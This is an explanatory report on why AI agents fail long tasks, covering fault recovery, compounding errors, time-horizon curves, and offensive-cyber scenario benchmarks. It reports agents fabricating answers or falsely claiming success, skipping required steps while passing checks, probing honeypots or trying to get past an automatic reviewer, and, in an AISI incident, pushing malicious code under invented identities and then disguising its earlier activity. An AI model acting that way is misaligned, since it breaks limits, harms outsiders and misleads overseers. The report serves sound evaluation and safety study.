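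The study found that agents that retried more fabricated answers less often. When a fault was lasting, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated an answer in 21% of runs, compared with 7% for agents that retried three or more times. Most of these false completions came from agents that had accepted bad data the first time they saw it.

### The strongest models on simple obstacles

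None of the agents in that study was among the strongest of late 2026. Gupta also tested two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on short office tasks that required the agent to file an issue and write a report on a software platform. Without advice, both models completed every recoverable task for which Gupta obtained a result.

That is a large change from the 37–45% drops of August 2025, but the tasks aren't comparable. Gupta's prompts supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so the agents only had to carry out the steps and check them. In a separate experiment with bursts of server errors, the kind of advice that had hurt GPT-4o mini still made GPT-6.1 Sol fail 17 tasks it otherwise completed, and didn't help it complete any others.

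Simple, clearly reported obstacles no longer seem to stop the best agents on short tasks. It is much less clear from these experiments how those agents cope with silent faults, or with several obstacles in a job lasting days. Recovering from a single injected fault also differs from recovering from problems the agent caused itself. *Recovery-Bench* (2025) starts agents partway through failed attempts, with the earlier mistakes still in their history, and finds that they perform markedly differently than they do from a fresh start. GPT-5 did poorly from a fresh start but significantly better when it had to recover.

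### When the obstacle is a rule

The standard version of Kaynar and colleagues' test prevented agents from changing a locked file's permissions to read it. When the researchers removed this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on tasks with a locked file rose from 10% to 82%, while the smallest Llama model still hardly ever succeeded.

Unlocking the file is a clever repair in a test environment, but on a company's computer somebody might have locked it to keep the agent out, and the error message may not show that. A fault-injection test that treats every obstacle as a malfunction rewards agents for getting past all of them.

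The most serious documented case comes from AISI's testing. In late July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges, the institute ran seven models on a hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

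In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on people being alert.

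This agent planned well but broke the rules, like the agent in the database example that used the administrator's password. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the 10 runs were not independent. The rate of 10 in 122 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would behave like this elsewhere.

The set-up made the behaviour easier. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm, but it had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation live. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules.

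That error was the failure to guarantee a second route, and it had real consequences. AISI sees good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models to break limits, and it is adding checks that its tasks can be solved in the intended way. But the error can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went outside the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

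Outside experts disagreed about how much blame belongs to the model. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that AI systems have long found shortcuts that technically achieve a goal, and that these agents did what people had built and equipped them to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes when they looked useful, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the main failure was the lack of monitoring.

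Mitchell is right that the permissive conditions created the opportunity. But only two of the seven models in the exercise went outside its limits, so differences between the models matter too. Those two may have been more willing to break rules, or the weaker models might have done the same if they had been capable of it.

AISI could not tell at first whether the agents knew that their targets were real. In October 2026, its report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* described a replay of the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This makes a simple misunderstanding a less convincing explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know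 how they would act outside a test. Anthropic's own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Prohibited targets

After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and surrounded them with honeypots, decoy targets that record any attempt to reach them. An agent that got stuck could keep working on its task or try to compromise the security infrastructure around the test. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the prohibited targets in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

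A second test begins just after an automatic reviewer has refused one of the agent's actions during ordinary office work. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it tries a similar command or exploits a weakness in the set-up to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

Retrying counts as a failure here, although it is the right response to a rate limit. An agent therefore has to tell whether a tool has broken or someone has refused permission, and a high recovery rate on broken tools doesn't show that it can.

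The results for Astra are encouraging because they suggest a more capable model can also be better at staying within limits. However, the developer tested its own model shortly before release, and the honeypots resemble an incident that OpenAI had already used to improve its safety training. Both models ran without their production safeguards, so the 56% doesn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol in normal use.

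### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks with an obstacle in the way. Only 80 of the tasks have another permitted route. A program checks only whether the final result is correct.

| How the run ended | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal within the rules | 60 | 45 |
| Reached the goal by breaking a rule | 0 | 15 |
| Stopped and reported the problem | 35 | 5 |
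| Reported success falsely | 5 | 35 |
| **Score** | **60** | **60** |

Agent A recovered in 60 of the 80 tasks where recovery was possible (75%), and Agent B in 45 (56%). Agent B also broke a rule in 15 tasks and gave its user a false report in 35. Both agents scored 60, so the score alone gives no basis for choosing between them. On a cyber range, the score could be more misleading. If evaluators record only whether an agent reached the objective, an agent that leaves the permitted area may score higher than one that stays inside it.

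These numbers are invented, but real agents also take shortcuts that can go unnoticed. In Gupta's main experiment, which used three older OpenAI models, agents had to read certain files before writing their report and verify the result afterwards. In 318 of 1,879 runs, they produced the correct files without meeting all the requirements, so a check of the files alone would have passed them. In 311 of those 318 runs, the agents had skipped some of the required reading.

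## Why does failure become more likely as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. It will finish a 10-step task about 60% of the time, but a 32-step task, the length of AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, only 19% of the time.

Researchers call this compounding. It would make long tasks harder even for an agent that never forgot its goal or lost track of its work. To show that length also causes failures in other ways, a study has to find more failures than compounding alone would produce.

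### Compounding and repair

If p is the chance of getting a step right, and all n steps of a task must go right, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. Agents can also repair some of their mistakes. If r is the share they repair, a step ruins the task only when the agent makes a mistake and then fails to repair it:

chance of finishing = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

The table shows the result for an agent that gets 95% of steps right.

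| Steps | No repairs | Half of errors repaired | Four in five repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 32 | 19% | 44% | 72% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 37% |

An agent that makes errors on 5% of steps and repairs four in five of them completes the same share of tasks as an agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none. Completion rates therefore can't distinguish the two, which is one reason to test agents by injecting faults.

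Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to calculate the longest task that a model will finish with probability s. If the model has per-step accuracy p and doesn't correct its errors, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 steps at 99.5%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point, even though the model could finish tasks twice as long. Ever smaller gains per step could therefore produce the steady doubling in METR's time horizons.

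The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that one error doesn't affect the chance of another. Real tasks break both assumptions. Success falls faster than the formula predicts if an early error makes later ones more likely, and more slowly if tasks differ in difficulty.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can make an agent seem to become more reliable as it works, even if the risk of failure never changes within any task. In a hypothetical test where half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and half carry a 10% risk, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 32 steps, 72% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, but only 3% of those on hard tasks. Nearly all the remaining runs are on easy tasks, so the average risk at the next step is 1.4%.

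### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied compounding to METR's data, measuring length in human working time. The proposal was that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of work that a human would need. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

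2^(−t/h)

If the 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For example, three stretches of work that each have an 80% chance of success have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of all succeeding. Ord thought the model's curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

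The predicted ratio was a little high even for METR's original estimates. These put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80% success, a ratio of 0.25. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives ratios between 0.17 and 0.25.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was much lower, at about a tenth. In March, METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

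But much of this gap comes from the way METR fits the curve. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. When the model does fail a few, those failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its record was now better, and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The 80% horizon went from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to nearly a quarter.

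Errors in the human times similarly tend to make the 80% horizon too short and, for the strongest models, the 50% horizon too long. So the later data are evidence against a ratio of 0.32, but they don't establish the right ratio.

Ord had already changed position by then. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter, k:

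2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 15% of the 50% horizon.

Estimates of the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data don't clearly favour either. Neither curve is therefore a reliable guide for work that requires a 99% success rate.

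### Does the risk change during a run?

A falling hazard would be good news about planning, since it would mean that agents become steadier as they work. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed mathematically that curves like Hamilton's can't establish this. The cause could be a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as in the example above. Hamilton's results are compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task. (Ord had mentioned the problem in a footnote in 2025.)

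Repeated runs can test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, completing a task twice is as hard as completing one task of twice the length, because both involve the same total time at risk of failure. Zhao tested this on METR's data. For the median model in the newer data, succeeding twice was about as hard as succeeding once at a task 1.6 times as long. Doubling a task's length therefore reduced the chance of success more than requiring a second success did.

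This points to a risk that rises with task length, but the strength of the evidence depends on which tasks are included. When Zhao used all the tasks, the result was statistically clear for nine of the ten strongest models METR tested, but it was clear for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

Agents may become more likely to fail as a run goes on, or long tasks may be harder from the first step, perhaps because they come with longer instructions and more files. Data that record only whether an agent finished can't separate these two explanations, so Zhao designed an experiment that could.

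Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, worked through chains of arithmetic. At each step, it multiplied its last answer by a number from one list and added a number from another. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of the longer one.

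Compounding can't explain this, because Zhao scored the same number of steps in both cases. The second model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse, with success on the first 48 steps 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to step 96.

Much of the increase in failures came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens on Qwen3-8B. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the increase, and asking for more steps also appeared to cause failures. When Zhao used the developer's recommended settings, the effect on Qwen3-8B was oddly concentrated in certain steps. The model made no more errors than usual in the first few steps, but its failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued.

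Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task with a short prompt. Its error rate returned to the level of a short task, so the later steps weren't inherently harder. The experiment shows that length can make an individual step harder, but the effect would probably be a different size in a large agent writing software, because both models tested are small and neither was using tools.

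### A model's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues had looked for such an effect a year earlier, in a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained all the necessary knowledge and the sequence of words was the plan, so the model only had to keep track of the total.

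Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. These models answered without reasoning first.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't explain the drop, because Sinha and colleagues scored each turn relative to the total before it. If the model had 40 when it should have had 50, and then correctly added 7 to get 47, the turn counted as correct.

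A longer conversation might be harder for a model to process whatever it contains, or the model might be reacting to its own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, researchers rewrote the conversation history, inserting answers with a chosen error rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Length alone reduced accuracy, since models with an error-free history were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They attribute this to training, which teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

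Larger models stayed accurate over more turns than smaller ones. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they became less accurate as the share of errors in it rose.

The exceptions were the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. Alternatively, the models may have stayed accurate because they worked out each turn afresh without referring back to their previous answers. Telling non-reasoning models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting earlier turns from the history reduced it.

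In a related test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. But that test had no earlier turns, so it doesn't show whether earlier mistakes would make GPT-5 less accurate.

This is the strongest evidence that one mistake can lead to another, because the researchers changed only the errors in the history. In real work, the effect could be larger or smaller. A failed command usually produces an error message, which gives the agent a reason to change course, whereas the model got no feedback on its errors in the running-total task. But Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including web shopping.

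### Committing too early

An agent can also carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong direction. Suppose one option earns 8 points now and nothing later, while another earns 3 points now and 10 on the following step. An agent that considers only the next step takes the 8, while one that looks one step further takes the 3 and ends with 13.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that most language-model agents choose in the short-sighted way. They tested this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts, one link per step. The network always contained a route to the answer, and nothing in it changed or broke. Using the same model each time, usually Llama 3.1 8B, they compared three ways of choosing a route: taking the best-looking next step, keeping several promising routes open, and simulating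 a few steps ahead.

Accuracy fell quickly with distance when the model took the step that looked best. Keeping several routes open helped only a little, because the model still ranked them by how good they looked so far. Looking ahead slowed the decline and helped the model recover from a wrong turn, which it rarely did with the other two methods.

They then chose the first step for all three methods. The methods performed equally well when that step was correct, and all failed when it looked good but led to a dead end. The first step therefore accounted for most of the difference between the methods in these problems.

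The paper also proves that choosing by immediate scores can do arbitrarily badly, however many routes the agent keeps open. This is a worst-case result, because the proof allows scores that don't reflect later outcomes and constructs an environment in which they mislead. A good model's scores may already partly reflect where each step leads, and a reasoning model can look ahead by comparing several plans before it acts. The proof therefore doesn't show that language models in general can't plan. Results from an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 are also weak evidence about the best models.

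Early commitment probably does the most harm when an agent can't undo its choices. For example, an agent moving a database might delete the backup to free space before the transfer has finished. This solves the immediate problem but does damage if the transfer fails.

### Leaving the usual path

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) found no early difference between successful and failed runs in a large set of real tool-using tasks. This suggests that the first choice does not decide the outcome of most long tasks.

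The records come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Lee focused on the 515 cases in which the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference.

For each task, Lee identified the usual tools as those used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with the usual set, divided by the number that appear in either. If the usual set has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

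Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The difference was not statistically detectable halfway through a run, but it was by three-quarters of the way through, and it was clearest at the end. An agent that had just used an unusual tool was also 22.7 percentage points more likely to use an unusual tool next.

Lee concludes that agents drift gradually off course, and that this causes them to fail. The pattern is real, but the causal claim goes further than the evidence. An agent that runs into a problem has to try something unusual, so the problem may cause both the odd choice of tools and the failure. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between runs could be responsible. (An estimate that restarting the most unusual runs would raise their success rate by 8.8 points is also a calculation, as nobody has restarted them.)

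The score does not measure what an agent does with each tool. An agent that opens the wrong spreadsheet in its second action is using the usual tool, so Lee's measure would miss the mistake until the agent chose an unusual tool. Early commitment could therefore still occur in Lee's data. The kind of task probably matters too, since an agent that picks the wrong calendar can often go back and pick another.

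Drift has a further problem as an explanation of why longer tasks fail more often. Lee found that departing from the usual path was associated with a larger difference on shorter tasks, and suggests that longer tasks offer more opportunities to get back on course.

Based on the runs in Lee's summary, about 15% of failures came from a model that succeeded at the same task on another attempt, and the other 85% came from models that failed all three attempts. The true share of failures due to chance must be higher than 15%, because a model with a 20% chance of success will fail three times in a row about half the time. Even so, most failures in Toolathlon look more like a lasting difficulty with the task than a single run going wrong by chance.

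### Forgotten goals and lost records

An agent may stop following an instruction because the scaffold has cut or summarised the relevant text, or because the agent no longer takes notice of text that is still in its context. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, call the first failure "memory limitation" and the second "catastrophic forgetting". For example, an agent shows catastrophic forgetting if it has been told never to touch a company's payment tables and later proposes deleting an index from them during a cleanup.

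The two problems need different fixes, because a larger context window would help an agent that has lost the text but would do little for one that has the text and ignores it.

Some runs look like goal drift and are hard to classify. In one, an agent had to write a file listing how often the word "error" appeared in each of seven logs. The file had eight lines instead of seven, so the agent opened it to find out why. It then abruptly began counting the files in an unrelated system folder. In another run, on a shopping site, the agent found that the latest cancelled order had cost $365.42, said it would report the figure after visiting the video games section, and went there. It kept leaving the orders page without giving the answer until it reached the limit of 60 steps.

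Neither case shows that length caused the drift. To test that, a researcher could give an agent the same instruction, introduce the same distraction after either 10 or 200 actions, and compare how often the agent abandoned the goal. The researcher would also need to repeat the 200-action version with the instruction restated just before the distraction. If the agent then abandoned the goal no more often than in the 10-action version, forgetting would be a good explanation. None of the studies in this section made that comparison.

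Each summary of an agent's history may also lose information, and this risk compounds over a long task. If the scaffold summarises the history ten times and each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact has about a 60% chance of still being there at the end.

A shorter history can also help. Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by deleting old turns, and Qwen3-8B recovered its accuracy when Zhao replaced the first half of the work with one correct number. That recovery depended on the agent keeping the right information, which Zhao could guarantee only by knowing the answer in advance. An agent that summarises its own work may pass on a mistake as fact.

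### Labelling failures after the event

Wang, Bai and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark to find out why agents fail as tasks get longer. They took tasks that GPT-5-mini completed in every baseline run and lengthened them by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. The tasks covered websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed.

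Success fell faster than compounding alone would suggest. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. If each increase in length had added another task of the same difficulty, the rates would have been about 86%, 79% and 74%. However, the agent had no chance to recover from errors on these tasks, because it wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out.

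To find the causes, the researchers defined seven types of failure: trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, catastrophic forgetting, accumulated errors and memory limitations. Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs. The researchers also compared a language model's labels with one person's on 40 failures, then used the model to label the full set.

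They measured agreement with kappa, which allows for the matches that two people would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two experts had a kappa of 0.61 with each other, and the model had 0.84 with the human annotator. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, the labels matched in about 77% and 90% of cases, respectively.

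So two experts reading the same record would still disagree fairly often about why the agent failed. The model's higher score means that it usually agreed with one person, not that it was more accurate than the experts. Forty examples are also few for seven categories.

Planning errors were the most common label for both models, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Memory limitations accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude's, while trouble with the environment accounted for 33% of Claude's. These differences suggest that no single weakness explains why agents fail long tasks.

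The fall in success as tasks get longer is well documented, but there is much less evidence that the mix of failures changes too. The paper says that planning and memory failures become dominant in longer tasks, but it breaks down its failure labels by type of task and by model, not by length. The large overall share of planning errors doesn't show that this share grows with length.

Some of the percentages also reflect how the researchers set up the tests. Planning errors make up 95% of failures on the robot tasks, where the agent only had to write a plan, and 37% on the operating-system tasks, where it could act and see the result.

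The order in which a labeller considers the categories can also affect which one they choose. Under the paper's rule for its worked examples, the labeller checks first for a change in the environment, then for a broken instruction, then for invented information, and only then considers forgetting, planning, accumulated errors and memory. An agent that forgets an instruction after 50 steps and then breaks it could therefore easily be labelled as having misunderstood the instruction.

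Accumulated errors, the category closest to compounding, made up 0.1% of failures on the operating-system tasks and none on the others. The labels probably record the initial mistake but not how it spread, since early mistakes are unlikely to matter so rarely in tasks with many dependent steps.

Labels like these help researchers choose what to investigate, but they can't prove a cause, because the labeller sees only what happened and has to guess what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can test a "memory limitation" label by restoring the missing text and running the agent again from the same point. If the agent still fails, the missing text wasn't the whole explanation. Sinha and colleagues made this kind of change when they edited the errors in a conversation, and so did Wang, Wu and colleagues when they forced the first move. Their findings are therefore better evidence about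 causes than HORIZON's, although their tasks are much further from real work.

### The models of late 2026

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Zhao's experiments, the most recent, date from November but used small open models released in 2025. HORIZON tested two models from 2025. The best performer in the Toolathlon records, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded at 38.6% of tasks.

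The effect of past mistakes is perhaps the most likely to have weakened, since some reasoning models were already unaffected by it in 2025. There is less reason to assume that early commitment or forgotten instructions have gone away. Better models may still fail, but later, on tasks longer than any in these studies.

The arithmetic limits how often today's best agents can leave errors unrepaired. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a 50% time horizon of about a working week. Suppose a 40-hour task contains one essential step for every five minutes of human work, or 480 steps. To succeed on half its attempts, an agent can leave an error unrepaired in only about 0.14% of steps. If it makes a mistake in 2% of steps, it has to repair roughly 93% of those mistakes.

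An agent could also reach the same horizon by making very few mistakes, even if it repaired few of them. It would cope badly with a broken tool or a blocked route. The agent that relies on repairs would be vulnerable to errors it can't detect, such as a tool returning plausible but wrong data.

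## Why did models with strong attack skills fail at complete operations?

In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved most of the security puzzles that Irregular gave it one at a time, but completed none of its simulated operations, which require many dependent steps. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex calls this the "composition gap". In Irregular's view, the model could use the individual techniques but couldn't reliably order and adapt them over a long attempt. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at similar operations.

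If Irregular is right, poor planning was the main reason skilled models failed to complete attacks, and much of that limit disappeared within a year. But a model can also fail a long operation because it lacks one necessary skill, because small error rates compound over many steps, or because the test set-up holds it back.

### How Irregular tests whole operations

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a draft published in late 2025, defines three levels of testing. At the task level, an agent uses a single skill. At the path level, it follows one branch of an attack through several steps, so it has to plan and remember. At the campaign level, it runs the whole attack, with obstacles, incomplete information and several possible routes.

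Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents. Its staff work out what decisions the attackers made and what limited their choices, then draw an attack tree, a diagram of the different routes to a goal and what an attacker needs before each step. They then build a new simulated organisation in which an agent faces similar choices. Some of these organisations have simulated employees who vary in caution and monitoring tools that react to the agent. Unlike in an atomic task, where the agent is given a well-defined problem, in a scenario it first has to work out which problems are worth solving.

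The tree also helps evaluators see where an agent went wrong. Irregular records context drift (losing the thread of the operation), wrong choices between branches, plans that lead to a dead end, and poor troubleshooting. It also counts impossible changes of state, which are failures of state tracking, as when an agent proceeds as if it had access to a computer it never reached.

Irregular acknowledges that the benchmark measures state tracking and the build-up of errors only coarsely, so the results show more clearly that an operation failed than why it failed.

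### Strong skills and no completed scenarios

Irregular also has a set of atomic tasks in three areas. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 80% on vulnerability research and exploitation (finding and using software flaws), 79% on network attack simulation and 49% on evasion (avoiding detection). According to OpenAI, which published the results on 18 December 2025, the model had up to 1,000 turns per challenge and attempted only medium and hard tasks. The scaffold compressed earlier work as the context window filled.

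Models had acquired some of these skills only recently. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, success on the hardest atomic tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn.

A model that succeeds at 80% of atomic tasks would finish a 20-step scenario only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰) if each step were as hard for it as an average atomic task and it repaired no errors. A model could therefore score close to zero even with perfect planning.

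This calculation is crude, since many steps in an operation are much easier than a hard atomic task. The 80% is also an average, which may combine tasks the model always solves with others it never solves. The model will always fail a scenario that contains even one step it can't do, however good its plan. Because the atomic tasks weren't taken from the scenarios, Irregular's comparison doesn't show whether the model could do each part of an operation it failed.

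Irregular's observations of the runs are better evidence of a planning failure. Its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, which was released in February 2026 and also completed no scenarios, describes frequent partial progress. The model often found a plausible way into a network, but then consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent across several stages or to adapt when an earlier assumption turned out to be wrong. OpenAI adds that the model often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and that Irregular then made it continue.

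These observations fit Irregular's explanation, but the company hasn't published how often each kind of failure occurred. Judgments about why a run failed are also uncertain, since two experts reading the same HORIZON runs often disagreed.

GPT-5.2-Codex did succeed at some multi-step tests, passing 8 of 11 scenarios on OpenAI's own simulated networks. But OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials, and an agent with a 10% chance of success on each trial would pass 81% of the time. OpenAI also notes that its networks contain fewer distractions than real ones and no defences that might disrupt an attack. So the model could complete some simple operations at least occasionally, and its score of zero in Irregular's tests applies to harder ones.

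### From zero to 59% in nine months

The first clear rise came on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had solved five of Irregular's 11 scenarios at least once. OpenAI said GPT-5.5 had solved seven by 23 April. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives almost the same result for the next model, which OpenAI released in July. The largest jump came in September, with GPT-6 Astra.

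| Model | Date | Network attack | Vulnerability research | Evasion | Scenarios solved at least once | Average scenario success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 of 11 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 7 of 11 | 26% |
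| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

(The last two dates are those of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).)

The number of scenarios fell from 11 to 10 between July and September, which could have made a high average easier to reach. The change probably didn't matter much, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27% in Irregular's September comparison, almost the same as in July.

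The models solved more scenarios and also became more reliable. With each scenario weighted equally, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 24% of its attempts at the five scenarios it could solve, GPT-5.5 in about 41% at its seven, and Astra in about 66% at its nine. Reliability matters because a real attacker may not get many attempts, and a failed one can alert the network's defenders.

### Skill, planning or elicitation?

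Improved atomic skills don't explain the first rise. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model related to GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 100% on network attack, 80% on vulnerability research and 53% on evasion when Irregular tested it in February. GPT-5.4 scored lower on all three, yet it solved five scenarios while GPT-5.2 Thinking solved one.

GPT-5.4 was not necessarily less skilled, because atomic scores vary between tests. When Irregular ran GPT-5.2-Codex again in February, its network score was 68% instead of 79%. But something other than measured skill must have improved, and better planning is the most obvious explanation. The improvement was only partial, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model still does worse in long scenarios that require sustained coherence.

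Evasion scores, meanwhile, stayed between 48% and 56% all year, so better evasion, at least as the atomic tasks measure it, can't explain the rise. An agent can therefore complete most of Irregular's scenarios with mediocre evasion skills, although that weakness might matter more against real defenders.

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is harder to attribute to planning. Irregular's atomic tasks had become too easy to show much further progress, except in evasion, but its FrontierCyber tests had not. In these tests, a model attacks real, current software and devices in which nobody has planted a flaw. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Astra was evidently much better at finding and exploiting flaws, which could have helped it through scenarios where Sol got stuck.

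(FrontierCyber isn't a pure test of skill either. Irregular estimates that one of the flaws Sol found would typically take an experienced practitioner several days to find and exploit, so some of these challenges probably require planning too.)

Compounding may also make the jump look larger than the underlying change. In a hypothetical operation with 20 equally difficult steps, an agent that finishes 27% of the time makes an error it doesn't fix on 6.3% of steps, while one that finishes 59% of the time does so on 2.6%. Fewer mistakes, better recovery or both could produce that change without a new kind of ability.

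Elicitation may explain part of the early rise. In December, Irregular warned that a different scaffold might improve GPT-5.2-Codex's scenario results. Two months later, it ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool but ran the comparison models in its own scaffold. The zero result for GPT-5.3-Codex may therefore understate its ability. Elicitation is less likely to explain why Astra did better than Sol, because Irregular compared the two in the same evaluation.

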